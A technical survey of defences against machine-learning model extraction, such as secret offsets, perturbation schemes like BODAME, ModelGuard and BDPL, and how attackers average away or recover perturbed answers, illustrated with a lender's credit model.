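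An owner who adds offsets to the answers as the model serves them can always give vetted customers unperturbed answers, and can switch the defence off for uses where even small errors matter. If the offsets are trained into the weights instead, everyone gets the same perturbed answers unless the owner also runs a clean copy of the model for trusted customers.

NXP's *Method for protecting a machine learning ensemble from copying*, a patent granted in 2022, comes closest to the secret grid. The owner trains several models for the same task, with different algorithms or different training data. A piecewise function uses each input as a seed to choose one of the models pseudo-randomly, and only that model answers. If the function is piecewise constant, nearby inputs usually go to the same model. Sending the same input again gives the same answer.

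The difference between two models' answers takes the place of the offset. If one model returns 0.45 for an applicant and another returns 0.52, the answer jumps by 0.07 where the server switches from one to the other. The server runs only one model per query, so customers wait no longer than usual, but it has to store all the models. The owner could also train a single network on the ensemble's answers, which would make this a training-time defence.

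NXP gives no test results. The design is weak on familiar inputs, where good models for the same task tend to agree, so the jumps are small unless the owner trains the models to disagree. Oliynyk and colleagues trace the idea of switching between models to a 2014 defence for support vector machines, a simple type of classifier. That defence picked one of several models at random to produce the answer.

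In another NXP patent, *Method for protecting a machine learning model against extraction using an ensemble* (van Vredendaal, Veshchikov and Michiels, 2023), the ensemble only detects attacks. The method compares the main model's output with the combined output of several models derived from it. If the comparison indicates that the input is adversarial, the server returns a randomly generated output.

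Trained-in offsets might also help an owner prove theft. Zhao and colleagues describe defences that create "honeypot" regions, where a stolen model makes predictable errors that help the owner recognise it. An owner with a secret grid could query a suspect model in 100 cells and count how often its answers deviate from f₀ in the direction given by the key. An unrelated model should match about half the signs, and would match 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time. This test would not detect a thief's surrogate that has smoothed the offsets away.

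Wang and Luan list two training-time defences, MeCo and Beowulf. MeCo trains the victim model alongside a generator that produces a perturbation for each input. Beowulf adds dummy classes during training, which reshape the decision boundaries. Neither assigns random offsets to secret regions.

### Optimising the perturbation instead of drawing it at random

Random offsets ignore how the attacker will train the surrogate. Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021), in *BODAME*, choose the served model by predicting what the attacker would learn from it. Let f be the true model, g the served model and h the attacker's copy. Customers' inputs come from a distribution Q and the attacker's queries from a distribution P. The owner chooses g to

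maximise the average of ℓ(f(x), h(x)) over Q,

where h is the copy that minimises the average of ℓ(g(x), h(x)) over P, and where the average of ℓ(f(x), g(x)) over Q is at most ε.

The last condition protects customers by limiting how far the served answers can differ from the true ones. The problem is called bilevel because the attacker's optimisation is nested inside the owner's.

Mori and colleagues prove that this defence has a limit. If P and Q cover the same inputs and the attacker uses the same class of models as the owner, the copy's average distance from the true model can't exceed ε. This is because the best copy reproduces the served model exactly, so it has the same error, which the owner has already limited to ε for the customers' sake.

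The result also covers the lender's grid, where ε is 0.01. An attacker who queries the model with realistic applicants, uses a suitable network and has unlimited queries ends up with a model whose mean squared distance from the original is 0.01, the same loss the lender's honest customers already accept. The attacker does worse only with a limited number of queries, a less suitable network or queries that don't resemble customers' inputs.

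A second theorem addresses the last of these. It assumes a single numerical input, customers and attackers who query separate ranges, and a copy whose slope can't exceed some L. The owner can then make the copy's error on customers' inputs as large as they like. Suppose customers' inputs lie between 0 and 1, the attacker queries between 2 and 3, the true answers are near zero and L is 1. The served model can return 1,000 throughout the attacker's range without changing the answers customers see. A copy that fits those false answers must return at least 998 for every customer's input, because its slope can't exceed 1.

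For the optimisation, Mori and colleagues assume that the owner knows the attacker's loss function, model type, training settings and queries, and, for neural networks, the starting weights. They concede that these assumptions are stronger than those of earlier defences. A secret grid requires none of this knowledge, but its offsets aren't aimed at any particular attacker.

The first experiment used models that predict a white wine's quality score from 11 measurements, with data on 4,899 wines. The owner and the attacker both used kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to known examples. Mori and colleagues can compute the best possible served model exactly for these methods. The attacker had 300 queries, which they shifted away from the owner's data by varying amounts. As the shift grew, the error of a copy of the defended model rose well above that of a copy of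 the undefended model. Rounding the answers to whole numbers, an older defence, had almost no effect.

At one of these shifts, the served model had a mean squared error of 1.477 on test wines, against 1.377 for the true model. The defence also worked about as well when the attacker sent 300 new queries from the same distribution. So the owner may only need to know what kind of inputs the attacker will send, not the exact queries.

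There is no exact solution for neural networks, so the owner simulates the attacker's training step by step, works out how a small change in the served model would alter the resulting copy, and adjusts the served model to make that copy worse. In the experiment on handwritten digits, customers sent zeros, ones and twos, while the attacker's queries came from one of three sets of digits. When the attacker sent sevens, eights and nines, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while the served model's accuracy fell only from 99.05% to 98.47%.

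The attacker was very restricted. The copy had the same architecture as the victim, and the attacker retrained only its final layers, for 15 steps on batches of 64 images. The owner had simulated exactly that procedure. An attacker who trains for longer or picks a different architecture would depart from the simulation, and the defence might be much less effective.

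## Which perturbations can an attacker average away?

Averaging many answers cancels independent errors, so a perturbation that is large in a single answer may have almost no effect on a surrogate trained on thousands of them. The owner might draw a new error for every query, fix one error for each region, or shift all the answers over a wide area in the same direction. To compare these options fairly, most of the examples below change the lender's probabilities by 0.1, which gives honest users a mean squared error of 0.01.

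### Fresh noise on every answer

Suppose the server adds +0.1 or −0.1 at random each time it answers. An attacker who sends the same applicant k times and averages the answers gets the clean probability plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1/√k. This standard deviation is 0.02 after 25 requests and 0.01 after 100.

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) leaves random perturbations out of its analysis because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. That average is a fixed function of the clean answer, though it may not equal the clean answer. For example, if a server adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability and caps the result at 1, a clean probability of 0.95 is returned as either 1 or 0.85, which average to 0.925. But an attacker who knows the rule can work out that an average of 0.925 must come from 0.95.

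Flipping hard labels at random fails in the same way. If the server flips each label with 20% probability, the majority vote of 15 answers to the same input is wrong only 0.4% of the time.

In *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) randomized the classifier itself by drawing one of several support vector machines for each query. In its simplest form, a support vector machine separates two classes with a straight line.

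Suppose the lender draws a new constant for its score on each request, from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The third applicant's average score is −0.2, so the service approves about 34% of requests for that applicant. An attacker who repeats the request many times would therefore get mostly refusals, which is also the average model's answer. For any linear classifier whose coefficients follow a normal distribution, more than half of the draws approve an applicant exactly when the average classifier does.

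Because the model is random, the attacker can also tell a near miss from a clear refusal by repeating each query and counting approvals. The second applicant, with an average score of −2.2, is practically never approved, whereas a near miss sometimes would be. A fixed model with hard labels would refuse both every time. Repeated hard labels from the random model therefore give the attacker much the same information as a soft label.

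### Offsets fixed by region

A model with trained-in offsets returns the same answer each time the attacker repeats a query, so the attacker has to average over different inputs. In the lender's grid, each cell has its own offset of +0.1 or −0.1. Suppose the attacker sends one applicant from each cell in a 5 by 5 block and uses the average of the 25 answers as the value at the centre. Because the offsets are independent, the mean squared offset falls from 0.01 to 0.01/25 = 0.0004.

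The price is some blurring. The clean probability also varies across the block, and its average equals its value at the centre only where the function is straight. For a square block with side w, the difference is about w²/24 times the sum of the function's second derivatives in the two directions. That sum is never more than about 5 in the lender's model, so a block with side 0.1 blurs the answer by at most 0.002. Larger blocks remove more of the offset but blur more:

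| Block of cells | Mean squared offset left | Squared blurring error, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.00012 | 0.00004 |
| 15 by 15 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 |

All the answers have to come from different cells, because answers from one cell share an offset.

The smoothed copy is closer to the original model than the served model is. With offsets of ±0.1, the served model's decision differs from the original's for about 6.8% of applicants, while a copy smoothed over 25 cells differs for only about 1%. The copy's fidelity to the served model does not rise above roughly 93%, but if the original model's decisions were better, the attacker gets better decisions than the paying customers do.

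An attacker who guesses the form of the original does better still. If they fit a formula with three coefficients to 100 answers from 100 different cells, the standard least-squares result gives a mean squared error of about 0.01 × 3/100 = 0.0003. Copying the undefended model exactly took three queries, so the defence has increased the number needed, but 100 is still very few.

Neural surrogates do much of this averaging without any special step, because of spectral bias.

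### What independent errors cost the attacker

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed the theory of this trade-off in *Model Privacy*, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society Series B* in 2026. They measure a defence by its utility loss and its privacy level. The utility loss U is the average squared difference between the served and clean answers over an honest user's queries. The privacy level is the copy's expected squared error when the original is the hardest function in its class to copy and the attacker uses the best available strategy. They compare only defences with the same utility loss, because returning pure noise would give a high privacy level but make the service useless.

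Their first theorem covers an attacker who predicts each answer by averaging the k nearest recorded ones, and who may choose any k. The original is a Hölder function of d inputs with exponent α, and the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as the customers'. If U is not too small, the copy's squared error after n queries behaves as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| Defence | Error of the copy |
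|---|---|
| None | at most n^(−2α/d) |
| Independent noise with variance U | (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) |
| The same constant, √U or −√U, on every answer | U |
| Any defence with utility loss U | at most U |

The second row comes from the same tradeoff as the block of cells. Averaging more neighbours cancels more noise but includes answers from points farther away.

The first two rows imply that an attacker needs about e^(−d/2α) queries to reach a squared error e without a defence, and about (U/e) · e^(−d/2α) with independent noise. The noise multiplies the number of queries by U/e, whatever the dimension or smoothness. The block of 25 cells has the same ratio, since 0.01/0.0004 = 25. An attacker who wants a copy with a tenth of the squared error in customers' answers needs about ten times as many queries as without the defence. An attacker who accepts the same error as customers needs almost no extra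 queries.

Wang and colleagues also compare stealing a model with collecting real data. Real observations are noisy too, and if their noise has variance σ², an attacker needs about σ²/e times as many observations as clean answers from the model. For example, a borrower either repays or defaults, and for a borderline applicant that outcome has a variance of 0.25 around the true probability. A perturbed answer has a variance of 0.01, so it is still about as informative to the attacker as 25 real outcomes.

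A smarter attacker doesn't do much better. For independent noise, the theory gives the same rate even when the attacker may use any learning method, and no way of choosing the queries beats that rate once the noise is large enough. So repeating one query and averaging the answers, though simple, is no more efficient than spreading the queries out.

Independent noise is an even weaker defence when the server returns only hard labels. For a linear classifier, the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the original shrinks like 1/n after n queries, with or without random label flips, as long as the server flips fewer than half of the labels.

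These results assume a new error for each query, but they should roughly hold for secret offsets as long as the queries fall in different cells. With two inputs, the attacker soon runs out of cells, and more queries don't reduce the error left after averaging over a neighbourhood. With ten inputs, there are far more cells than anyone could query.

### Shifts that neighbouring answers share

Averaging cannot remove a constant perturbation. If the server adds 0.1 to every answer, the copy learns the original plus 0.1, and its squared error stays at 0.01 after any number of queries. The last row of the table shows that no defence does better than this by more than a constant factor against a nearest-neighbour attacker. The attacker can always return the recorded answer to the closest query, whose average squared error is U plus a small amount due to the distance from that query. Mori and colleagues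 found the same kind of limit for their optimised defence.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has only the queries and answers. In practice, an attacker who also knows whether 400 borrowers repaid can estimate the shift by comparing the average answer with the share who repaid. The estimate has a standard error of at most 0.025, and the attacker can subtract it from the answers. An attacker who only needs to rank applicants can skip this step, because a constant shift leaves the ranking unchanged.

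In most neural classifiers, adding the same constant to every class score changes neither the probabilities nor the winning class, because the softmax function that converts scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. To change the output, the owner has to shift one class's score relative to the others. Adding 0.4 to the lender's score for approval shifts the decision boundary, and the service then approves some applicants whom the original model would have rejected, about 6.7% of all applicants. A surrogate trained on the labels learns the shifted boundary. In the theory for linear classifiers, the surrogate's error rate stays proportional to the share of labels that the shift makes wrong.

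Resisting averaging conflicts with making the model less smooth. A constant offset adds nothing to the Lipschitz constant L, and a slowly varying one adds little. The offsets that raise L the most change from cell to cell, and those cancel when the attacker averages over neighbouring cells.

An owner could mix the two. Suppose each offset is the sum of a part that the whole neighbourhood shares, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the mean square, and an independent part. After averaging over m cells, the attacker is left with a mean squared error of

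0.01 · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With ρ = 0.3 and m = 25, that is 0.0033, and adding more cells cannot bring it below 0.003. The independent part of the perturbation only delays the attacker, but the shared part permanently degrades the copy.

Wang and colleagues analyse long-range dependent noise, which falls between a constant error and independent noise. The correlation between two errors that are j places apart in the sequence falls only as j^(−γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is small, errors far apart still tend to point the same way. Averaging n such errors leaves a variance of about U · n^(−γ) instead of U/n. With U = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, an average of 10,000 answers still has a squared error of about 0.0016, against 0.000001 for independent noise. The attacker needs 100,000 times as many queries to reduce that 0.0016 tenfold.

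Their fifth theorem adds this leftover to the error from independent noise. The leftover is the larger of the two only if γ is below 2α/(2α + d). For a Lipschitz function (α = 1), this threshold is 1/3 with four inputs and 1/6 with ten. With many inputs, the function is already so hard to learn that moderately correlated noise makes little difference.

The order in which errors are correlated also matters. A server that receives all the queries in one batch can sort them by input value before adding noise, so that neighbouring inputs get similar errors. With one input variable and evenly spaced queries, this slows the attacker more than correlating the errors in random order. If the attacker waits for each answer before sending the next query, the server can only correlate errors in order of arrival, which may let the attacker learn faster. Trained weights return the same answers whatever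 the order of the queries, so correlated errors in the weights have to be correlated by input value.

### Perturbations designed for a known learning method

The ceiling of U applies to nearest-neighbour attackers, who never predict anything beyond the answers they have recorded. Other learning methods extrapolate, and a defender can exploit that. Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise targets an attacker who fits polynomials of a single input and lets a statistical criterion pick the degree. The original is a polynomial of degree p. The server waits for all n queries and then works as follows:

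1. It chooses a target degree k greater than p.
2. It computes a first pattern, which is the k-th power of each queried input.
3. It computes a second pattern, which is the part of that k-th power that no polynomial of lower degree can reproduce at the queried inputs.
4. It scales both patterns to the same length, adds them, and scales the sum so that the utility loss equals U.

The second pattern makes every simpler fit look bad, so the criterion picks degree k. The first pattern then makes the resulting polynomial inaccurate at inputs the attacker didn't sample.

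For example, suppose the original is a straight line, the target degree is 2, and the attacker queries the inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With U = 0.01, the server changes the five answers by +0.077, −0.031, −0.046, +0.030 and +0.200. These changes lie exactly on a parabola, so an attacker who fits a parabola to the answers gets the original line plus the changes. The copy is off by at most 0.2 at the queried inputs, but by 0.82 at 1.5 and 1.8 at 2.

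The second theorem assumes that the perturbation is large enough to change the attacker's choice of degree, and that extreme inputs are rare enough that a sample of n queries will almost certainly miss them. The copy's error is then at least of order k^γ · U, where γ now depends on how the inputs are distributed. For normally distributed inputs, γ = 2 and k can be 4·ln n, about 28 for 1,000 queries. The ratio of the copy's error to the utility loss therefore grows without limit as the attacker sends more queries. By comparison, a polynomial copy's error falls like U/n under independent noise and stays at U under a constant perturbation.

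Wang and colleagues tested this with the quadratic (2x − 1)². The attacker sent between 20 and 500 queries, and each defence had a utility loss of 0.25, about as large as the function's mean square. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Independent noise hardly helped, long-range dependent noise helped more, and a constant perturbation helped more than either. Only Order Disguise made the copy's error larger than the utility loss. Results were similar when the attacker used two other criteria to choose the polynomial's degree.

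A second defence of this kind targets attackers who select variables automatically. The server pushes its answers towards values that the irrelevant variables could have predicted, so the attacker picks the wrong variables. In an experiment where the original model was a linear formula in 40 variables, 15 of which mattered, and the attacker sent 50 queries, this defence gave the largest error of the five compared.

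Both methods depend on knowing how the attacker learns and on seeing the queries before answering. An owner who trains perturbations into the weights has to fix them before any query arrives, and could at best design them for the inputs an attacker seems likely to send. The attacker can also switch methods. One who suspects Order Disguise could fit nothing above degree 3, or use nearest neighbours, and the ceiling of U would apply again.

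The largest experiment in *Model Privacy* used a language model that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. It was trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The attacker sent it 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 sentences, converted each sentence into a list of numbers with a ready-made language model, and trained a small neural network on the answers. Without a defence, 1,000 queries gave a copy with 85% accuracy. At an assumed one cent per answer, those queries cost $10, compared with more than $1,000 to label the original training set.

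Two earlier defences and a method that randomly shuffles the class probabilities had at most a limited effect. Wang and colleagues' method, Misleading Shift, finds the class that the model predicts most often for the attacker's queries and adds a constant δ to that class's log-probability in every answer. Copies trained on these answers predicted that nearly every comment was normal. Their F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most of the toxic comments with few false alarms, was close to zero.

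The attacker in this test trained on the answers without correcting them. But Misleading Shift changes the log-odds of every answer by the same δ, so an attacker who works out δ can subtract it and recover the clean probabilities exactly. Knowing roughly what share of the queried comments is toxic might be enough to estimate δ.

### Recovering the clean answers

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can use the collected answers to estimate the model's undefended outputs before training the surrogate. ModelGuard studies this step for image classifiers. Its attackers know the perturbation method in full, can reproduce it on their own machines and may send unlimited queries.

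The simplest recovery method is smoothing, in which the attacker sends several slightly shifted, rotated or stretched versions of an image and averages the answers. Averaging also blurs the answers, and on photographs of 200 bird species this lowered the accuracy of a copy of an undefended model from 71.28% to 66.08%. When the service returned only the winning class, smoothing raised the copy's accuracy from 49.10% to 53.33%, because the averaged labels contain some of the information in the missing probabilities.

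A stronger method uses a lookup table. The attacker runs the known perturbation method on many possible clean answers and stores each result. For each answer from the service, the attacker then averages all the clean answers that could have produced it. Tang and colleagues prove that, with a complete table, no method has a lower average squared error. If only one clean answer could have produced the result, the attacker recovers it exactly. In their test, Tang and colleagues used a partial table built around the true clean answers, which a real attacker would not have, so their results probably overstate how well the attack works.

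They compared the defences at 50,000 queries of photographs from ImageNet. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim. Except for the service that returns only the winning class, the defences in the table could change an answer's probabilities by at most 1.0 in total, and none changed the winning class. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy after plain training and after the most successful of the attacks they tried:

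| Defence | 256 object types, plain | Best attack | 200 bird species, plain | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 82.80% | 49.90% | 71.16% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 32.14% | 67.69% |
| Winning class only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 49.10% | 53.33% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 52.97% | 55.56% |

MAD, an earlier defence, chooses each perturbation to push the attacker's training in the wrong direction, and ModelGuard-W maximises the attacker's loss directly. Both look strong against plain training but lose most or all of their effect once the attacker recovers the clean answers. Testing only against plain training would have ranked the defences in almost the reverse order.

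ModelGuard-S still works because it discards information. It keeps a growing list of stored answers for each class and returns the first one that is close enough to the clean answer. Many clean answers therefore produce the same result, and an attacker cannot use a lookup to recover the original. The protection is moderate, as a stolen copy reaches 75% accuracy instead of 83% on the object photographs. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the best attack reached between 85% and 88% against every defence and against the undefended model. With so few classes, the winning class alone is enough to train a good copy.

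Returning the first suitable stored answer, rather than the closest, prevents an attacker from gaining information by repeating queries. The closest stored answer for an image can change as queries arrive and the list grows. When Tang and colleagues returned the closest answer instead and sent all 50,000 object-photograph queries twice, 2,335 answers changed. For those images, averaging the two answers cut the average distance from the clean prediction from 0.300 to 0.193. That was too few images to affect the copy's accuracy much, but perturbations fixed in the weights avoid the problem altogether.

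Secret offsets for each region resist the lookup table better than MAD does, because the offset depends on where the input lies and not just on the clean answer. If the served model returns 0.555, the clean answer could be 0.455 or 0.655, so the attacker's best guess from that answer alone is the mean, 0.555, which is no improvement on the served answer.

An attacker can break this protection by combining the table with smoothing. An average over the surrounding 25 cells is typically within 0.02 of the clean answer, so it might come out at 0.47. Of the possible clean answers, only 0.455 is close to that, so the attacker learns the clean answer exactly without the secret key. Repeating this for three applicants gives the three coefficients of the lender's model. This works because there are only two possible offsets. An owner could instead draw each offset uniformly between −0.173 and 0.173,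 which gives the same mean square of 0.01. The attacker could then no longer identify the exact answer, but averaging over 25 cells would still reduce the mean squared offset to 0.0004.

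## Does it help to perturb the region around the decision boundary?

When a service returns only hard labels, an attacker can copy only the decision boundary. A surrogate disagrees with the victim only on inputs that fall between their two boundaries. An owner who wants to perturb as few answers as possible might therefore choose the ones nearest the boundary. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) argue in *BDPL* that most extraction attacks depend on carefully placed queries in this region, while most customers' inputs lie far from it. If so, perturbing answers there should hurt attackers much more than customers.

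### Who sends queries near the boundary?

Attackers who see only labels have good reason to query near the decision boundary, as in the halving search on the lender's model. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats copying as active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples it wants labels for. Its attacks were 5 to 224 times more efficient than earlier ones on kernel support vector machines, a type of classifier that can have a curved boundary. The attack in *Efficient Model Extraction* (2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for inputs on which the victim model has low confidence, since these lie near the boundaries between classes. The counterfactual explanations that Dissanayake and Dutta used to train their surrogates also lie close to the boundary.

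Other attackers can stay away from the boundary. An attacker who solves equations for the lender's coefficients can use only clear-cut applicants, so perturbing only borderline answers doesn't affect this attack. An attacker with data like the victim's, as in the CIFAR-10 attack, may not need to search for the boundary either.

A thief who wants accuracy also loses little by getting the boundary wrong. Suppose the lender's probabilities are accurate, so that 55% of the applicants who score 0.55 repay. The strip where the probability lies between 0.41 and 0.59 covers 12.5% of the square of income and debt. A copy that guesses at random inside the strip and matches the lender elsewhere disagrees with the lender on 6.25% of all applicants. But the lender's decisions in the strip are right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the copy's overall accuracy falls by only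 0.6 percentage points.

For the same reason, customers lose little accuracy when the owner perturbs answers near the decision boundary. But the perturbation mostly harms thieves who want fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the model's answers.

### A zone of randomised answers

Zheng and colleagues' boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) is an answer-time defence for classifiers that return hard labels. It is named after differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much an output can reveal about a secret. The owner picks a distance Δ, and inputs closer than Δ to the decision boundary form the boundary-sensitive zone. The server randomises its answers to inputs in this zone and answers all others exactly.

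A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the server can't calculate an input's distance from it directly. Instead, the server moves the input by Δ up and down along each coordinate in turn and checks the model's label at each of these points. If any label differs from the original, the boundary must lie between the two points, so the input is in the zone.

Zheng and colleagues scale every feature to run from −1 to 1 and usually set Δ to 1/8, a sixteenth of the range. On the lender's scale of 0 to 1, that is 0.0625. The third applicant has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.7, which gives a score of −0.2 and a refusal. Raising the income to 0.6625 gives a score of 0.175 and an approval, so this applicant is in the zone. No change of that size flips the decision for the other two. The zone covers probabilities between 0.41 and 0.59.

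For an input in the zone, the server keeps the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and otherwise returns the opposite one. The owner chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more flipping. At ε = 0.64 the server flips 22% of the labels in the zone, and at ε = 0.01, the setting in most of the tests, it flips 46.5%. That is equivalent to discarding 93% of the labels and tossing a coin for each. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) treats BDPL as one case of a general defence that selects a set of inputs and randomises the labels there.

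The server also stores each randomised answer and returns it again if the same input comes back, so an attacker can't uncover the true label by repeating a query.

### What the guarantee covers

The formula for p comes from a condition that Zheng and colleagues call ε-boundary differential privacy. It requires that, for any two inputs in the zone, the odds that the true labels are the same rather than different lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε after an attacker has seen both returned labels.

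Suppose the two returned labels match. The true labels also match if the server kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². They differ if the server flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of these probabilities equal to e^ε and solving for p gives the formula. At ε = 0.01 the odds are at most 1.01 to 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing from two answers about whether the boundary runs between the two inputs.

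The condition limits what two answers reveal, but an attacker can combine thousands. It therefore doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. The server decides independently whether to flip each new input's label, and it returns the true label 53.5% of the time. If an attacker sends 1,000 different inputs from a small patch on one side of the boundary, the majority answer is correct about 98.7% of the time. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because no input repeats.

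The derivation also assumes that, before seeing any answers, the attacker thinks the two true labels are equally likely to match or differ. But real attackers know that two almost identical applicants nearly always get the same decision, and that the boundary of a linear classifier is a straight line.

An attacker can even use the zone to find the boundary. If the lender's debt is fixed at 0.5, the boundary lies at an income of 0.5 and the zone runs from 0.4375 to 0.5625. The attacker queries 200 incomes spaced 0.005 apart. Every answer below the zone is a refusal, every answer above it is an approval, and the answers inside it are mixed. The point halfway between the lowest approval and the highest refusal estimates the boundary with a standard error of about 0.006. Without the defence, a binary search needs about seven queries for similar precision. BDPL therefore makes the attacker use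 nearly thirty times as many queries here, but it doesn't stop the attack.

Later, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues added a version in which the perturbed zone has no sharp edges for an attacker to find. The server estimates each input's distance from the boundary and replaces ε in the formula with ε · distance/Δ. An input on the boundary gets either label with equal probability, and answers become more reliable with distance. But the chance of an approval now rises steadily from the refused side to the approved side and equals one half exactly at the boundary, so an attacker can fit a curve to the labels and locate the boundary where the curve crosses one half.

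This version also flips answers far from the boundary. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, the values used in the main tests, the server flips 36% of labels at a distance of 1/8 from the boundary and 12% at a distance of 1, which is half the range of a feature.

### Results on small models and images

The 2019 tests used two datasets, one of edible and poisonous mushrooms and one of census records labeled by whether income was above $50,000. For each, Zheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression, the same type of model as the lender's, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. The attacker knew the type of model, searched for the boundary along lines between inputs with opposite labels, and trained a copy on the answers.

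With more than 5,000 queries, BDPL lowered the copy's fidelity by up to 12 percentage points on inputs in the zone around the decision boundary, where copies make most of their errors. If that zone held a fifth of all inputs and the copy's fidelity elsewhere were unchanged, a 12-point drop in the zone would lower overall fidelity by 2.4 points.

Zheng and colleagues also compared BDPL with a server that flips labels at random everywhere, at a rate chosen to give the copy the same overall fidelity. The copy of the BDPL server was 5 to 7 points less faithful inside the zone around the boundary. This is good evidence that, for the same loss of overall fidelity, perturbation protects the boundary better when the server concentrates it there.

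Flipping labels everywhere looks weak in other tests too. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* found that flipping answers with a small constant probability is ineffective, and suggests that an owner may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a server that flips 10% of the labels from networks that classify the members of a graph, such as the users of a social network. The paper's attack remained the best of those compared, and the paper concludes that extraction is difficult to defend against even if the defense makes the model somewhat less accurate.

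The width of BDPL's zone mattered more than the amount of flipping in it. Widening the zone by raising Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered the copy's fidelity by up to 12 points, while increasing the flipping by lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4. Fidelity stopped improving after 5,000 queries in most cases and after 20,000 in the slowest, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a limit that no number of queries can overcome. More likely, the attacker's method failed. Each step of a line search relies on the previous label, so a wrong label sends the search in the wrong direction, and it ends at an arbitrary point in the zone. Unlike the adaptive attackers that Tang and colleagues tested, this attacker did not try to recover the clean answers.

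A large minority of ordinary customers are near the boundary in the datasets used to test BDPL. The journal version reports how many answers to ordinary test records BDPL left unchanged for eight combinations of dataset and model. It left more than 80% unchanged in seven of them, and nearly 90% in four of those seven. Because the server flips 46.5% of the labels in the zone, 10% of answers changed means that about 21% of the records were in the zone, and 20% changed means about 43%. The share was higher still in the eighth case, logistic regression on the census incomes.

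Zheng and colleagues defend the trade-off with an example in which the attacker used 15,000 queries to raise fidelity from 90% to 97%. BDPL cancelled this gain but lost 11% of honest answers, which they count as only about 1,500 queries. But the server flips answers for every customer whose queries fall in the zone, whether or not anyone is attacking, so the loss grows with the service's total traffic.

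### Images and the corner test

The journal version extends BDPL to models with many classes. When an input is in the zone, the server finds the most common class among the corner points whose labels differ from the original, and flips its answer only between that class and the original one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two larger networks, which classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker queried them with ImageNet photographs, chosen either at random or by a strategy that favours varied images and images near the boundary.

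| Victim | Drop in the copy's fidelity, random queries | Drop, boundary-seeking queries |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |

The defence had more effect on the attacker who looked for the boundary, which supports the reasoning behind it. But the effects are small, and customers lost up to 10% of their correct answers.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the corner test is partly to blame, because it may behave unexpectedly with thousands of input dimensions. The test is exact if the boundary is locally flat and distance means the sum of the absolute changes along all coordinates. With ordinary straight-line distance, it misses many inputs that are within Δ of the boundary. For a linear classifier with 3,072 equally weighted input dimensions, moving Δ along one coordinate changes the score only about 1/55 as much as moving Δ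 directly towards the boundary, so the test finds only inputs within about Δ/55 of the boundary.

The test is also slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 corner points, and the server can stop early only if it finds a flip. It must check all of them for an image outside the zone, so customers with clear-cut inputs would wait longest. The journal version checks only a sample of the corners, which saves time but misses more of the zone. As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose running the test in one of the network's internal layers, which has far fewer dimensions.

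### Building the zone into the weights

A training-time version would avoid both the corner test and the stored answers. The owner would generate inputs, use the original model to find those in the zone, and train the served model on altered labels there. Flipping each label independently wouldn't work because the trained model would average out the flips, so each cell of the secret grid needs a fixed label.

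The lender's zone contains about 310 of the 2,500 cells. Suppose the key marks each of these as "approve" or "refuse" with equal chance. If the service returns only labels, this gives nearly the same protection as offsets of ±0.1 across the whole square. The clearest advantage of perturbing at the boundary is that the served model has to store about 310 arbitrary values instead of 2,500, which leaves more of its capacity for the real task.

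An attacker who wants a perfect copy needs about 2,000 random queries inside the zone to see every cell. But an attacker who only wants the original model can ignore the pattern. The approvals and refusals in the zone balance out, so a straight line fitted to many answers ends up in the middle of the zone, where the original boundary was. This attacker then gets better decisions than the customers, 6.25% of whom receive a changed answer.

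The owner could hide the boundary by placing the zone off-centre. Suppose the lender's zone covers scores from −0.2 to 0.55 instead of −0.375 to 0.375. The fitted line settles at a score of about 0.175, and the copy disagrees with the original on 2.9% of applicants, however many queries the thief sends. The server still changes the answers for 6.25% of customers, so customers remain worse off than the thief.

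### Adding classes that no customer asked for

Another training-time approach adds classes to the model that take up space between the real ones. *Beowulf* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer security conference CCS, describes a defence of this kind.

Suppose the lender adds a third class, "borderline", and trains its model to choose it throughout the zone. The model then has two boundaries, at scores of −0.375 and 0.375. By the cube-counting argument, the number of queries depends on the length of the boundary, so copying both should take roughly twice as many queries as copying one.

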